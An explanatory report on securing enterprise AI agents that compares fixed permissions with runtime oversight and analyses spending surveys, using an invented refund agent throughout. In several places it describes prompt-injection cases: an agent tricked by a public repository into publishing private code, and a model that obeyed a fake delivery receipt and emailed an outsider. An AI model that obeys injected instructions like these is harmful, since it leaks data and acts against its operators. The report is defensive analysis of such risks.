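# Static permissions and runtime oversight in enterprise spending on AI agent security

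## Permissions set in advance and oversight while the agent runs

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. If a customer asks about a broken kettle, a chatbot can only write a reply, but an agent can look up the order and refund the customer, because its operator has connected the model to the company's systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists office work, security analysis and software deployment among the likely uses in large organizations.

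A company can limit an agent before it starts work through provisioning-time controls, which set the account it uses, the tools and data it may reach, and the kind of machine it runs on. It can also use runtime oversight, which means observing, judging, approving or stopping the agent's actions while it works. A company can do both. Deciding which controls belong in each category is harder than it looks, but it has to be done before anyone can tell whether companies spend more on provisioning-time controls than on runtime oversight.

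An invented example helps. A retailer runs a refund agent that deals with customer complaints. The agent has three permissions:

- to read the messages that customers send to the support inbox;
- to look up orders, without changing them;
- to issue refunds of up to $200 each.

Everything else is off limits. The agent cannot edit a customer's account, for instance, or send money anywhere except back to the buyer.

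### From a customer's message to a refund

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The software around the model passes it the message, along with a list of tools and the inputs each tool expects. The model outputs a structured request to look up order 12345. The software, not the model, carries out the lookup and returns the result. The model uses the result to propose the next call, and this loop may run many times before the customer gets an answer.

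Many agents list and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to outside systems. The July 2026 version, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a tool server limit its list to the tools that the caller's granted rights cover. A permission can therefore take effect before the model receives the list of tools.

The payment system wants proof of who is asking, so the software attaches a credential to the call. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, compare the main types. The crudest is a static API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it, so the receiving system cannot tell the agent from a thief. A token issued under OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access, carries named rights called scopes. A scope such as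 "email.send" still leaves open which recipient the agent may write to, and for what task. A third type, workload identity, proves which program is running and where. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, describe, the platform issues such a credential automatically and it expires within minutes. (Both work for a company that builds this kind of product, and they report no measured outcomes.)

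A gateway may sit between the agent and the payment system and examine each call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells one, and AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how it handles a refund much like those of the invented retailer. The gateway receives a token that names the user "refund-agent" and a call to the refund tool with an order number and an amount of $450. It uses both to check whether this user may take this action through this gateway with these inputs. A written rule permits refunds below $500 for that user, so the call goes through. The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it.

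Even a rule this short can be coded incorrectly. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to the language used for these rules, states the requirement as "$500 or less", but its condition accepts only amounts below 500 and would reject a refund of exactly $500. The retailer would need to check for the same error at $200.

### The controls in the order they act

The first step is registration, in which the company's IT or security staff record that the agent exists, who owns it, which tools it may use and who may use the agent. They decide what to allow based on its intended purpose, since it has not yet done anything. Done properly, registration gives the agent a scoped identity, which means it has its own managed credentials that are limited to set permissions and not shared with any person or other agent. Identity and access management (IAM) refers to the systems and products that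 issue identities and grant, review and revoke permissions for both people and software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies in five countries, recommends keeping a trusted registry and refusing any agent or key that is missing from it. However, a register covers only the agents that somebody declared, and anyone who can call an API can create an agent, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out.

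The same staff usually set the agent's permissions next, using the same information. They are guided by the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its task needs. An engineer can read the code of ordinary software to see what it needs, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to apply the rule to such a system and offered no answer themselves. According to Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at deployment that covers everything its role might require. Each of these is a static permission, a right to use a tool or data source that stays the same whatever the agent is doing. For example, the refund agent can issue refunds even when no customer has written in.

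Permissions can also be narrower. Noyan tests a small classifier that reads each task's description and, before work begins, grants only the permissions it predicts the task will need. For high-impact actions, the six agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials, which the system issues when they are needed.

The sandbox, the last control set up before the agent starts, is a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect if other controls fail. Engineers define its limits in advance in terms of files, network connections and running programs, and the operating system enforces them. A sandbox can stop a command that would erase a disk, as Surapani and colleagues note, but it cannot check whether a particular email or payment belongs to the task, because its limits are not defined in those terms.

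Runtime enforcement is an automatic check that can block an agent's action just before it takes effect. People write the rules, and software applies them using the information available where the check sits. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) gives the job of writing rules to security, compliance and operations teams, who can change a rule without touching the agent's code. Surapani and colleagues count six places for a check, ranging from a guard beside the model, through wrappers around individual tools and gateways in front of them, to the service that carries out the action. They find a recurring trade-off between how much information a check has and how hard it is to avoid. A check close to the model can use the customer's message and the agent's earlier steps, but the agent may reach a tool by a route that bypasses it, while one close to the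 payment system is hard to bypass but often has little more than a credential and an amount.

Oswal and Cadeddu observe that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not specify which payments it may make. A permission to make payments has to specify at least the amount.

Human approval means that a person must consent before a given action goes ahead. The approver decides at that moment, based on whatever the screen shows. Surapani and colleagues think a bare "Allow this action?" is nearly useless. They want the prompt to show the operation, its inputs, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the agent, and to let the person edit or narrow the request as well as accept or refuse it. The six agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The MCP specification has a weaker rule that there "SHOULD"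 always be a human able to deny a call. In technical standards, "should" means a recommendation that a developer may have reasons to ignore.

The July 2026 protocol makes it easier for an agent to wait for approval, even if a supervisor takes an hour to respond. According to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation, servers commonly kept a paused task open while a person decided. Under the new protocol, the server replies that it needs input and closes the request, and the agent's software tries again once the answer arrives.

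Alongside these controls, runtime monitoring records and examines what an agent does, with or without the power to stop it. Security staff or automated detectors judge the agent's behavior, sometimes live and sometimes the next day. They can look beyond a single call to the messages the agent read, the tools it used, its written reasoning and its behavior the week before. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agent logs are large, repetitive and hard to extract useful information from. Some companies use another AI system to monitor their agents, and the research firm Gartner calls such a system a guardian agent. The logs may later serve as control evidence, the records an auditor accepts as proof that a control exists and works.

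Monitors look for problems such as prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an agent reads lead it to act against its operator's wishes. The refund agent is exposed to this because it reads messages from strangers all day.

The standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency accepts either a human "in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, or a human "on the loop", who monitors the agent and can step in. But it also calls for a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

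The last step is to stop the agent and revoke its permissions. An on-duty engineer may do this after an alert, or software may do it when a set trigger occurs, such as a leaked credential or an abnormal pattern of calls. How quickly the agent stops depends on the design. If the company only declines to renew a credential, the agent can keep running until the old one expires. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a kill switch that the system checks on every request, which stops the agent at its next action. Surapani and colleagues would keep a retired agent's record so that investigators can still trace what it did.

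### Where the two kinds overlap

The boundary between provisioning-time and runtime controls is less clear than the sequence above suggests. The retailer's staff set the $200 limit months ago, which makes it a provisioning-time control. But the limit has no effect until the gateway compares it with an actual refund, which it does at every call, and that is runtime enforcement. Companies that skip the runtime check get into trouble. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a support agent whose system checks permissions once, at start-up, and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over one component can keep using that old approval for account functions that should have needed a new check each time.

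Spending caps also make it hard to separate permissions set in advance from runtime oversight. A limit of $200 per refund doesn't restrict how many refunds the agent issues in a day. The retailer can write a cap on the day's total in advance, but whether it blocks a refund depends on what the agent has already done. AWS offers rules that depend on earlier events. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that goes through only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. Other rules use a count of actions or a running total.

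Rules that depend on an agent's history are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a case in which an agent makes three simultaneous requests to transfer $2,000 each, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because the total is still zero at each check, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third. History-based rules also lose the automated mathematical analysis that AWS provides for its simpler rules, so a company gains finer control but loses some ability to verify it in advance.

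AWS also discloses that the history covers only one session and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. If the retailer's refund agent opened a new session for each customer, the total counted against a $1,000 cap would reset to zero with every conversation, and the daily total would have no limit.

Other systems also combine permissions set in advance with checks made while the agent runs. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, one policy can combine a condition on the current request, a condition on the session's history and a risk score that another program computes at runtime. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a check that blocks network traffic after an agent has read sensitive local data, even though the agent has permission for each step separately. In *Agentao* (2026), a permission check can end in "allow", "deny" or a prompt to a person, so the same policy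 can grant permission in one case and require human approval in another.

Noyan distinguishes two choices that people tend to conflate. The first is whether a system checks the whole set of permissions before a task begins or follows the sequence of actions during the task. The second is whether it can block actions or only observe and log them. Any combination is possible. AWS's gateway has a setting for the second choice, and a company that leaves it on "log only" is using an enforcement product only for monitoring.

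A security manager who pays for such a gateway could truthfully report it in a survey as access control, runtime protection or both, depending on how the question is worded. Two surveys could therefore report different splits between the two categories even if no company had changed its spending.

A rough test for most cases is whether anything the agent does or reads between two identical requests can change the answer. The $200 limit is a static permission, whatever software applies it, because nothing the agent does or reads can change the answer. A rule based on a running total is runtime oversight, even if someone wrote it a year ago, because the agent's earlier actions can change the answer. A right that expires at midnight is still a static permission, because the answer changes with the time rather than with the agent's conduct.

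By this test the refund agent as first described has permissions and no oversight. The retailer could add any of these:

| Runtime check | What it needs to know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Order match | Who sent the message, who placed the order, what the item cost | Block the refund |
| Repeat refund | Earlier refunds on the same order | Block the refund |
| Running total | All refunds in the past hour, across every session | Block or pause |
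| Message screening | A score for signs of prompt injection in the customer's message | Block, or pass to a person |
| Human approval | The message, the order, the amount and the agent's stated reason | Let a staff member approve, reduce or refuse |
| Log review | The full record of messages, calls and refunds | Reveal patterns afterwards |
| Stop switch | Whether staff have switched the agent off | Refuse every further call |

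The order match is a borderline case. Its rule never changes and doesn't depend on the agent's past conduct, but applying it requires knowing which customer's message the agent is acting on. The refund call in AWS's trace contains only an order number and an amount, so the retailer would have to build its own link between the call and the message.

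## What the spending figures show

The claim that companies favor static permissions over runtime oversight could mean three things. One is that companies already spend far more on identity and access products, most of which they bought for other reasons before they had any agents. Another is that they also spend most of their new money for agents on these products. A third, narrower meaning is that the runtime tools companies buy only monitor agents. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one could be true of a company without the others.

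### Money that was already going to identity

Gartner expects organizations worldwide to spend $23.1 billion on identity and access management (IAM) in 2026, 11.4% more than in 2025 at constant exchange rates. The figure comes from a paid Gartner forecast that Louis Columbus analyzes on Software Strategies Blog. Gartner (2026) forecasts $2.8 billion for the market in securing AI. The IAM figure is about eight times as large, but that ratio alone is not enough to conclude that spending heavily favors permissions.

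Most of the $23.1 billion has little to do with agents. IAM products mainly verify the identities of employees and customers and control what they can access. The total also excludes identity management for AI agents and other software, the one item directly relevant to the question, because Gartner counts that spending on top of its forecast.

Some of this money does pay for controls on agents. In a 2026 Gartner survey that Software Strategies Blog cites, 34% of organizations managed their agents' identities with tools designed for people, and another 15% had no defined approach. If the retailer gives its refund agent an account in the staff directory, a product bought for people now limits an agent. But Gartner's total doesn't show how much of the spending goes to accounts like that.

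Recent increases in identity and access management (IAM) budgets are also weak evidence that companies prefer permissions to runtime oversight, because companies are raising other security budgets too. Gartner's *5 IAM Technologies Stuck in Pilot and How to Move Forward* (2026) reports survey data in which 56% of chief information security officers (CISOs) had raised their IAM budgets in 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for Zhang and Colby's *The New Security Agenda* (2026), and 87% expected security spending to rise, according to a summary by Trent (2026) with the same title. The consulting firm BCG found that more than half of CISOs planned to spend more on cloud security, data security and threat intelligence, which it calls their highest priorities.

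Gartner forecasts that IAM spending will grow 8.6% in 2027, to $25.5 billion, more slowly than information security spending as a whole, at 11.6%. That implies about $23.5 billion for 2026, slightly more than the total above. Within IAM, user authentication, the largest line concerned with people, grows 2.7%. Privileged access management, which controls powerful accounts, grows 11.7%, and identity governance grows 10.8%. Columbus reads this as a slow shift from authenticating people to governing machines. That may be right, but companies also buy privileged access management and identity governance to control human administrators. Of the five new identity technologies that Gartner found stuck in pilot projects, four concern people: deepfake detection, identity checks for staff, decentralized identity and identity wallets.

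The comparison of $23.1 billion with $2.8 billion has a more basic flaw. It sets everything companies spend on identity and access management (IAM) against a small, new category and leaves out what they already spend on monitoring their systems. Long before agents arrived, companies paid for software and staff to detect intruders and cut them off. In the same Gartner forecast, spending on managed security operations, in which an outside firm does this work, reaches $17.3 billion in 2027, and spending on managed detection and response reaches $12.6 billion. Spending on endpoint protection, which monitors laptops and servers and can block programs on them, grows by $2.9 billion that year, while IAM spending grows by about $2.0 billion. If IAM counts as spending on permissions that predates agents, these categories should count as spending on runtime oversight that predates them too, and it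 is then no longer clear that spending tilts heavily toward permissions.

Companies' existing security systems may still favor permissions in practice. An agent needs a credential before it can touch a company's systems, so existing access controls apply to it from the first day, even if they fit it poorly. Existing monitoring may not detect the agent at all. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told the technology news site VentureBeat that an agent using a person's browser looks "indistinguishable" from that person. To tell them apart, an analyst has to trace which program started the browser, and most companies' logs don't record enough to do that. CrowdStrike sells products that do this tracing, so Zaitsev has a commercial interest in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible.

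Companies do have many identity products, and agents do encounter them, but it is unproven whether the whole inherited budget leans toward permissions. Testing that would require comparing IAM and detection spending, each divided between human users and agents. Even the overall totals depend heavily on definitions. The research firm IDC puts 2026 security spending $63 billion above Gartner's figure, a gap more than twenty times Gartner's figure for the whole market for securing AI. The totals differ because the two firms count different things, as Columbus explains.

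### How much new money there is

The market for securing AI is small but growing fast. Gartner expects it to grow 83% in 2026 and another 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion. The 2027 increase would be $1.9 billion, nearly the same as the increase for identity and access management (IAM), even though existing budgets may allocate eight dollars to IAM for each dollar spent on AI security.

Gartner divides the market into four named segments and a remainder. The descriptions in the table are of what such products usually do.

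| Segment | 2026 ($ millions) | 2027 ($ millions) | Usual job |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | Test AI applications for flaws and screen what goes in and out |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | Find the AI services that staff use, and limit them |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | Keep inventories, policies and records |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | Apply rules to traffic between applications, models and tools |
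| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | Not specified |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | |

Gartner's categories don separate spending on static permissions from spending on runtime oversight, so the split can't be calculated from them. Gartner records a gateway sale the same way whether the gateway applies a fixed limit, applies a rule that depends on the agent's history, or only keeps a log. Almost half the spending is in "Other", and the total covers chatbots and other AI applications as well as agents.

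Gartner has also estimated spending on guardian agents, the AI systems that supervise other agents. They account for less than 1% of agentic AI budgets, and Gartner projects that this share will reach 5–7% by 2028. Both figures are shares of what companies spend on agents as a whole, not of what they spend on securing them, so they don't directly show that companies neglect oversight. Guardian agents are also only one form of runtime oversight, and a company that relies on staff approvals, gateway rules and log reviews would spend nothing on them. Showing that companies prefer permissions would require knowing what share of the same agentic AI budgets goes to permissions.

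Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, surveyed 300 enterprise leaders in February 2026. On average, they put 6% of their security budgets toward risks from AI agents, according to Stojan (2026), *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, an article by an outside contributor to VentureBeat. The survey also asked about "security or fraud" incidents driven by agents. For a company like Arkose, such incidents can include other people's agents attacking a customer's website, so some of the 6% may not be spent on securing a company's own agents.

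VentureBeat asked a similar question in June 2026. For VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*, it surveyed 107 people at organizations with more than 100 employees. Participants selected themselves, and two-thirds came from companies with 1,000 employees or fewer. Three-quarters either made the final decision on AI purchases or had a say in it. VentureBeat itself calls the results directional rather than precise. On the share of the security budget that goes to securing agents, they answered:

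- 5% or less: 34% of respondents;
- 6–10%: 46%;
- more than 10%: 24%.

The answers add up to 104%, which is more than rounding can explain, so a few respondents probably gave more than one. The typical company still falls in the 6–10% band, and Arkose's average of 6% is at the bottom of that band. The two surveys' results are roughly similar, with agents getting a small part of the budget in both.

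The survey figures don't agree with the market figures. Gartner puts worldwide security spending at $247.5 billion in 2026, including $9.0 billion for consumer software. Without the consumer software, six percent of that spending is about $14.3 billion, five times what Gartner expects companies to spend on securing AI of every kind. Survey respondents are probably including spending that Gartner counts in other categories, such as part of an existing identity system, a cloud security tool that also covers agents, or perhaps their own staff's time. Averaging company percentages also gives a firm with 200 employees as much weight as a bank. Or respondents may be guessing, since few companies had a separate budget line for agents. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 34% of organizations were creating one and another 22% were moving money from elsewhere.

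Forecasts differ in the same way. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that the share of cybersecurity budgets spent on agentic solutions will more than triple to 15% by 2029, which implies less than 5% now. Gartner expects the market for securing AI to reach $16 billion in 2030, about 4% of the $373 billion it forecasts for all information security. Both firms expect fast growth, but they must be measuring different things.

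Other surveys confirm that AI has become a higher priority. ETR (2026), a technology research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. *AI Trust Outlook*, by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, reports that 57% of respondents had dedicated budgets for securing AI. Neither result shows how much of the money goes to deciding what agents may access and how much goes to checking what they do.

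### What companies buy for their agents

In the June VentureBeat survey, 47% of respondents said they observe agent activity, 49% said they enforce scoped permissions at runtime, and 30% said they isolate their highest-risk agents in sandboxes. The difference between the first two figures is about two companies out of 107.

Whether this counts for or against permissions depends on how one classifies the middle answer, "enforce scoped permissions at runtime", which 49% chose. A retailer whose gateway checks only the $200 limit would choose it, and so would one whose gateway also checks the day's running total. The survey doesn't distinguish between them. If most of the 49% resemble the first retailer, permissions and sandboxes together are well ahead of oversight, but if most resemble the second, oversight leads.

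The 47% figure also probably understates how many companies monitor their agents at all. Respondents could choose more than one answer, but the three percentages add up to only 126%, or about 1.3 answers per person. Few systems can block a forbidden call without recording it, so many companies that enforce permissions probably also keep logs but didn't say so, likely because respondents picked the description that fit them best.

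The balance was different in a later wave of the survey, in which 65% of companies enforced permissions and only 18% isolated high-risk agents, according to VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*. Only 8% did both, compared with about 12% if the two choices were unrelated, so companies that isolated high-risk agents were less likely than others to say they enforced permissions. That would be a strange security strategy, which again suggests that people were choosing between descriptions rather than listing every control. Credential sharing fell only slightly, from 69% of organizations in June to nearly two-thirds in the results in VentureBeat's *Agentic security*.

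Enforcement of scoped permissions rose by 16 points in the later wave, which seems to support the claim that companies adopt permissions first. But sandboxes are also set up before an agent starts, and their use fell by 12 points. Both changes could reflect a different mix of respondents. In June, 35% of companies with up to 1,000 employees isolated their riskiest agents, compared with 20% of larger ones, so a wave with more large companies would show less isolation even if no company had changed its practices.

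BCG got a much lower figure for monitoring. With the expert network GLG, it surveyed 302 CISOs and other security practitioners in March 2026 and asked 70 of them about specific controls. Only 16 of the 70 (23%) were applying monitoring or logging to agents, half the share that said they observe agents in VentureBeat's June survey. BCG asked which capabilities a company was "actively applying", a stricter test than asking which description fits. If BCG is right, monitoring of agents is rare, which supports the premise more than anything in VentureBeat's data, but the sample is small.

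Few companies are considering agent identity products, which suggests that little new money is going into permissions. In VentureBeat's June survey, 59% planned to adopt, add or replace an agent security product within a year, but only 12% of all respondents were considering an identity product such as Okta for AI Agents or Microsoft Entra Agent ID. Most had not already solved the problem, since only 32% gave every agent its own scoped identity.

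Okta, which sells identity products, reports much stronger demand. It commissioned a survey of 150 buyers about Cross App Access, a method of controlling what agents can reach across applications. Okta's *Survey* found that 76% considered it a critical or strong influence on what they buy or renew. The two results are compatible because Okta asked whether people would like a feature in software they were already buying, and most people like extra features, while VentureBeat asked which products they were considering. A company might want every application to support agent permissions but have no plan to pay for a separate identity product. It might also pay for one from its IAM budget without considering it "agent security".

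McKinsey projects that spending on agentic solutions will concentrate in identity, governance and data. This is the clearest support for the claim that new spending favors permissions, but it is a forecast of what companies will do by 2029. McKinsey also expects detection and security operations to adapt to handle machine activity.

However, a Cloud Security Alliance survey found that organizations base their decisions about agents on the risk of an action and on human authorization "rather than static permissions". This is notable because Token Security, which sells identity security for machines and agents, commissioned the survey. But the survey is about policy, and writing a rule that risky actions need approval costs much less than building a system to enforce it.

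The venture capital firm Felicis, which surveyed 45 security leaders in the spring, also sees demand for runtime oversight. In *CISOs Have Budget for AI Security*, Storm, Bartus and Wang report that securing AI is the biggest single reason budgets are rising, and they name runtime governance of agents as the most promising starting point for a new company. Investors look for products that customers lack, so their enthusiasm may mean that companies want runtime oversight but haven't yet found a product they like. Gartner's Shailendra Upadhyay similarly expects adoption to speed up as runtime protection and gateways "become more reliable".

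Surveys of security budgets may also miss part of what companies spend on oversight. Engineers often buy the tools that record an agent's steps and score its work, because they need them to find ordinary bugs. *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes five surveys that VentureBeat ran side by side in June. Questions on reliability and evaluation went to 157 respondents, separately from the 107 who answered on security. If the retailer's engineering team pays for a tool that flags strange refunds, the security chief could truthfully report spending nothing on it. The surveys could also miss spending on permissions, because a week that an engineer spends trimming an agent's permissions doesn't appear in the security budget either.

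The claim that new agent spending favors permissions is weakly supported at best. McKinsey's forecast, the rise in enforcement between VentureBeat's waves, and BCG's low figure for monitoring fit the claim. The small number of companies considering identity products does not, and none of these sources compares dollars spent on permissions with dollars spent on oversight. A better survey would ask each company how much it spent on each agent control over the past year, including staff time and engineering budgets, and whether the agent's behavior can change what the control allows. The second question would separate the 49% who "enforce scoped permissions at runtime" into those whose controls apply fixed permissions and those whose controls respond to what the agent does.

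### Monitoring that only watches

The complaint that companies pay for monitoring but cannot stop an agent rests largely on an earlier VentureBeat survey, published in April 2026 as *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats*. This survey also covered organizations with at least 100 employees, and ran in three waves between January 6 and March 15. It had 108 respondents (38 in January, 50 in February and 20 in March), slightly more than half of whom worked in technology or software. According to the article, monitoring took 24% of security budgets in February and 45% in March. VentureBeat attributes the low February figure to early movers having shifted money into runtime enforcement and sandboxing, and concludes that companies are "stuck at observation".

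The figures don't firmly support the conclusion that companies are stuck at monitoring, which depends on trusting 20 respondents in March over 50 in February. VentureBeat describes the March wave as directional because so few people answered. The February figure of 24% is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion, since VentureBeat says some companies had just moved on to enforcement.

The 24% and 45% figures may not be shares of budgets. VentureBeat may have asked people where they were investing most and reported the share who answered "monitoring". The figures match 12 people out of 50 and nine out of 20, but this is weak evidence because any even percentage fits a sample of 50 and any multiple of five fits a sample of 20. The article's other budget figures are better evidence, because they are clearly based on counts of people. It reports that the share of companies with flat AI security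 budgets rose from 7.9% to 16% between January and February, which means three respondents and then eight.

If the monitoring figures are also counts, the change from 12 of 50 to nine of 20 could easily be due to chance. Even with random samples and no real change, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in ten. These samples weren't random, and different people answered each time. Another VentureBeat series moved almost as much in a single month. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share of companies that let agents change live systems on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Plumb interprets the drop as growing caution, which may be right, but differences in who answered could also have contributed.

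The respondents' stated priorities also suggest that they want more than monitoring. In all three waves, between 68% and 72% ranked preventing unauthorized actions as their top priority for agent security. The importance of audit trails varied far more, from 50% in January to 28% in February and 65% in March. Someone who wants prevention may still buy only monitoring, perhaps because it is easier to install or because a false alarm in a log does less harm than a blocked payment. The survey shows only that such buyers would not be getting the prevention they said they wanted.

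The June survey, with 107 respondents in one wave, gives a steadier picture of the controls companies have. It found 47% observing their agents and 49% enforcing. These nearly equal shares are hard to reconcile with the claim that tools that only watch dominate the market. But VentureBeat did not publish the share of companies that only observe, which is needed to test that claim and could be anywhere from zero to 47%.

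Product settings would give a better answer than another survey, because some companies may leave a gateway like AWS's in "log only" mode. The firms that run such gateways for their customers could count how many are set to block and how many only to record, separately for agents that can move money or delete data. This count would also include companies that start in "log only" mode to test their rules and never switch to blocking.

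## What permissions can and cannot prevent

The technical case for permissions is strong. An agent that lacks a permission cannot take any action that requires it, no matter what the agent reads or how badly its model reasons. The retailer's refund agent, for example, lacks permission to edit customers' accounts, so no message to the support inbox can trick it into editing one.

The retailer could instead write "never edit an account" into the agent's standing instructions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that such an instruction makes a bad action less likely but does not block it. If the retailer withholds permission to edit accounts, the agent cannot edit them.

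A fixed permission also produces the same result for the same request every time, so the retailer's staff can run test requests through the gateway before launch and expect the same results a year later, unless somebody has changed the rules. The check does not have to recognize an attack, so unfamiliar wording that might get past a prompt-injection filter does not affect it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) relies on this property to make injected instructions fail when they need authority the agent lacks, however persuasive they are.

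*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in a single repository takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, even if nobody had noticed the instruction.

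The guarantee holds only if the agent can't gain access some other way. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about identity for AI agents, warns that even an agent with narrow permissions may exploit a vulnerability or come across a forgotten credential. If the refund agent's server also holds an administrator's key in a configuration file, the worst outcome is whatever the administrator could do.

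### Credentials that expire and credentials that agents share

Long-lived API keys are often the quickest way to get an agent working, according to NIST, but they often end up in configuration files and logs, where a thief may find them. A short-lived token gives the thief much less time to use it. Some newer tokens also require the caller to prove possession of a secret key, so a thief can't use a copied token without that key.

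Expiring permissions limit the agent itself as well as anyone who steals its credentials. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unneeded authority an agent holds during a task. It counts the permissions that the agent could use but doesn't need at each step, then adds up the counts. If A(t) is the set of permissions available at step t and P(t) is the set that the step needs, the total is the sum of |A(t) \ P(t)| over all steps.

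A refund takes three steps, each of which needs one permission: read the message, look up the order, pay the refund. The total depends on when the agent holds each permission:

| The agent holds each permission | Reading | Looking up | Paying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the whole task | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| From its first use onward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only during the step that needs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

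Across 12 constructed workflows of four to seven steps, the average totals were 26, 13 and zero. An agent with every permission in its field averaged 117. The zero was guaranteed because the program that issued the permissions already had the correct steps.

Yu and colleagues also tested a small model, Qwen2 7B, on a simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt with an instruction to send another one to an outsider. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had the right to send, and in none of the three where that right had expired. The test covered only one workflow and one weak model, and the attack came after the approved message, which favored the defense. A hidden instruction in a customer's first message would reach a refund agent before the payment step, so the agent could misuse its right to pay while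 that right was active.

None of this works well if agents share credentials. Suppose the retailer's marketing agent, which exports customer lists, uses the same account as the refund agent. The account then needs the permissions of both, so anyone who takes control of the refund agent can export the customer list. Staff can't revoke one agent's access without stopping the other. The logs show only the account's name, so investigators can't tell which agent did what. Similarly, Oswal and Cadeddu note that when an agent borrows an employee's credentials, every later log attributes the agent's actions to the employee.

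In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organizations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human identities. More than two-thirds could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

There is some evidence that companies with shared credentials have more incidents. In VentureBeat's June survey, 47 of the 74 companies with shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss in the past year, against nine of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own scoped identity. Because the second group is so small, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gap runs from about −1 to 46 points, so the true difference could be zero or very large. The interval also assumes a random sample, which this wasn't.

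The two groups are also less distinct than they look. About 34 respondents said every agent had its own identity, but only 22 are in that group in the comparison. Respondents could pick several answers, so the other dozen or so apparently also reported sharing and were counted in the other group.

The number of agents a company runs could also explain part of the gap. A company with 50 agents has more opportunities both to share credentials and to have an incident than a company with two. Company size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, which was concentrated among companies with up to 1,000 employees, but size is a poor guide to how many agents a company runs. The way shared credentials can lead to incidents is a better reason to avoid them than this survey's results.

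### Deciding what an agent needs

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the agent will need. But Kaptein and colleagues note that the same agent may take a different route each time it does the same task. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle but forgets the order number. The refund agent might ask for it on one run, and on another search for orders by email address or try the courier's tracking page. The retailer can either permit the email search and the tracking page in case the agent needs them, or accept that some runs will fail.

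The permissions an agent needs also change between tasks. After the GitHub assistant summarizes issues, its user may ask it to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code.

Even a fully specified task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that this is true of 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office data, and 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. For example, if an agent needs a meeting date that appears in both a mailbox and a calendar, permission to read either is enough, but each exposes different data. Ranking permissions by severity often doesn't settle the choice, because Microsoft's scale gives the same level to a permission that reaches 355 endpoints and one that reaches 11.

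Besides limiting an agent's choice of tools, Surapani and colleagues would restrict whether the current step may use a tool, which inputs the tool accepts, how much data it returns and what a helper agent inherits. For example, the refund agent needs an order's price and date but probably not the customer's home address.

Models can't be relied on to choose the least powerful tool that can do a task. In a benchmark that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. Training can help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks, and the rate of errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79% in the run they selected. They still recommend keeping permission checks and sandboxes.

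A company can also start with very few permissions and add more after reviewing which actions were refused. The system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt, so that staff can decide whether to allow it in future. The first customers to need something unusual will have to wait, but the company doesn't have to predict every permission an agent will need.

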